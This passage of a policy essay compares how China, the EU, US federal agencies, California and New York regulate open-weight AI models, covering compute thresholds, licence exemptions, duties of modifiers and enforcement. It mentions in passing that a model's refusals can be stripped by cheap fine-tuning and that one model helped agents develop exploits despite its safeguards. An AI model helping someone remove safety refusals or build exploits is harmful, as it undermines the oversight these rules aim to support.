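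China has had rules on generative AI services since 2023. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the rules apply to both open and closed models but focus more on content, intellectual property and users' rights than on tests for dangerous abilities.

Companies may be reacting to the draft before it becomes law. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model and that Alibaba introduced its newest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. They also include Kimi K3.1 Pro in this trend, but Moonshot announced that model eight days after the draft appeared, so it must have filtered the training data earlier, perhaps because it expected such rules or for reasons of its own. Alibaba might likewise have withheld its weights for a different reason,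 such as selling more hosted access.

### Counting computing power

China's draft uses the same computing threshold as California, while the EU's is ten times lower. A common rule of thumb for the computing in a model's main training run is

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Dividing a threshold by six times the active parameters gives the amount of text a model could train on before crossing it:

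| Model | Active parameters | Tokens to reach 10^25 (EU) | Tokens to reach 10^26 (California, China's draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 3 billion | 556 trillion | 5,560 trillion |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 billion | 42 trillion | 417 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 50 billion | 33 trillion | 333 trillion |

Developers that disclose how many tokens they trained on usually report tens of trillions. A small coding model is therefore far below either threshold, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could be close to the EU's. This formula leaves out the additional computing used for reinforcement learning.

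ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the Chinese models trained with the most computing used about 2 × 10^25 operations. That is twice the EU threshold and a fifth of California's, which is 10^26. This explains why China's draft adds a limit on parameters, since a mixture-of-experts model such as Kimi K3 can exceed that limit with well under 10^26 operations.

### The EU's exemption for open models

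The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on their models, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

A developer that publishes a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties, provided that the weights and information about the model's architecture and use are public. If it is based outside the EU, it also doesn't need a representative there. It must still have the copyright policy and publish the training summary. Qwen3-Coder-Next's Apache licence should qualify. Mistral's licence for Devstral 2 probably doesn't, because the European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that require some commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

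The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations. A developer can dispute the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold. Developers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Özcan and colleagues note that the code acknowledges the difficulty of monitoring published weights, and so encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release and on warning the companies that use the model.

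The AI Act applies to foreign developers who make a model available in the EU, and the Commission's guidelines count uploading it to a public repository as making it available. If the developer's licence excludes the EU, a company that puts the model into a product for the European market takes on the developer's duties.

### When someone else modifies the model

Someone who modifies a model can also become a "provider" with legal duties. According to Tse and colleagues, this happens once the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, the rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. The modifier's duties then cover only the modification.

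Cursor says it used about three times as much computing on Composer 2 as Moonshot had on the Kimi base, which is about nine times the guideline's threshold. If Cursor offers Composer in the EU, it is probably a provider. Ai2 trained SERA-32B cheaply and would be far below the threshold.

So would someone who removes a model's refusals for tens of dollars. Safety researchers worry most about this kind of change, and it could increase the risk far more than Ai2's did. The Act's wording about systemic risk might cover it. A test based on the amount of computing used is easy to apply and spares thousands of harmless modifiers, but it won't detect the removal of refusals.

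### What the Commission can do since August 2026

For the first year, developers had these duties but the Commission could not enforce them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, test models itself, and require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

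A recall of published weights could make the developer take down its page, but existing copies would stay in use. A fine works only against a company with business or assets in Europe, such as Alibaba or Mistral.

### US federal policy

Federal policy has mostly favoured open models. In July 2024, a Commerce Department agency advised the government not to restrict open weights yet and to collect evidence of their risks. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged American companies to publish weights. When Özcan and colleagues wrote that month, no enforceable federal rules dealt specifically with open-weight models. President Trump had already revoked his predecessor's order requiring developers of the largest models to report to the government.

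Export law has also been lenient toward published weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, with an exemption for open ones, and the Trump administration dropped the controls in May. The government can still act against closed models. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its strongest models, a restriction it later lifted. A similar request to Z.AI about GLM-5.3 would be useless, because people who already have the weights can run the model without logging in.

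The US government has relied on testing and rules for its own staff in its approach to Chinese models. Several federal agencies and states barred DeepSeek from government devices in 2025. These bans limit what employees can install, but private companies can still host the weights. The Action Plan also directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models.

CAISI doesn't need a developer's permission to test published weights, but it may publish its findings late. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI (2026) published its assessment on July 17. The agency found that the model was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and that its safeguards didn't stop it from helping agents develop exploits. The assessment isn't binding, but hosts and customers can take it into account.

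### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. Covered developers must publish a report on a new model by the time they deploy it, and large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework. The law counts making a model available for others to copy or modify as deployment, so it covers publishing weights.

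After release, developers have to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. This requirement works better for hosted models, because a company that publishes weights may never learn of an incident.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. After amendments it closely resembles California's law, but it gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident. Both laws could apply to a foreign company if people in the state use its model, but the computing threshold excludes the Chinese models, since ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model above it as of October 20, 2026. Meta, which published Muse Spark Open, easily meets the revenue test and would have to comply if the model crossed the computing threshold. Neither law requires a developer to get approval before it releases weights.

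### Whom the rules bind

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who has duties | Before or after release | Foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI and Z.AI framework | Voluntary | Developers that adopt it | Mostly before | If they choose |
| China's export registration | In force | Exporters of listed technology | Before | Only for technology from China |
| China's export bans and licences | Draft | The same exporters | Before | Only for technology from China |
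| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force and enforceable | Developers and major modifiers | Both | Yes, if they offer the model in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Developers above 10^26 operations | Both | In principle |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Mainly large developers above the same line | Both | In principle |

None of these rules imposes duties on someone who only downloads a coding model and runs it at home. They can affect such a user only by influencing whether the developer releases the weights and what the model is able to do. Ordinary criminal law still applies to any computer break-in.

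### Objections from supporters of open models

Supporters of open weights argue that restrictions protect the companies that sell closed models. Tse and colleagues accept much of this, and list competition, independent research, support for neglected languages and better defences among the benefits of publishing weights. In response, they propose limiting strict treatment to models near the frontier and offering narrower access before refusing a release altogether. That would work for a bank or university laboratory that can apply for access, but less well for volunteer maintainers.

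Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can release, with minimal testing, a model that another considers too dangerous to release. They conclude that developers need common standards. A supporter of openness might instead conclude that the careful company should stop holding back. Common standards would have to apply in both China and the US to change much. At present, the laws that come closest to covering the leading open models are China's export rules and the EU's Act.

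The deepest disagreement is over the burden of proof. Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on "demonstrated safety", and argue that the absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't show that these models are safe. But if David Krueger is right that existing tests can't show a system to be safe, no developer could meet that standard, and it would amount to a ban on open release. The framework's green zone is more workable because it requires acceptable risk instead of proof of safety. Waiting for clear evidence of harm is risky when a release can't be undone, and there is already some evidence. Ding and Anderson report that in October researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

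Critics of computing thresholds point out that a large model can be harmless and that a smaller one can become good at hacking with the right post-training, as GLM-5.3 showed. Özcan and colleagues concede that size is an imperfect measure of risk. Regulators use thresholds anyway because a developer can work out in advance whether its model will cross one. The EU also lets the Commission designate models below its threshold, and China's draft adds the top-ten test, which catches more of the models that matter but makes it harder for a company to know whether its model is covered.

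Supporters also worry that legal duties will drive away students and small firms. The EU's exemption, its test for modifiers and the American revenue limits largely address that concern. A student who fine-tunes a Qwen model and posts the result has almost nothing to file under the EU or American rules, whether the fine-tuning helps the model write better tests or removes its refusals.
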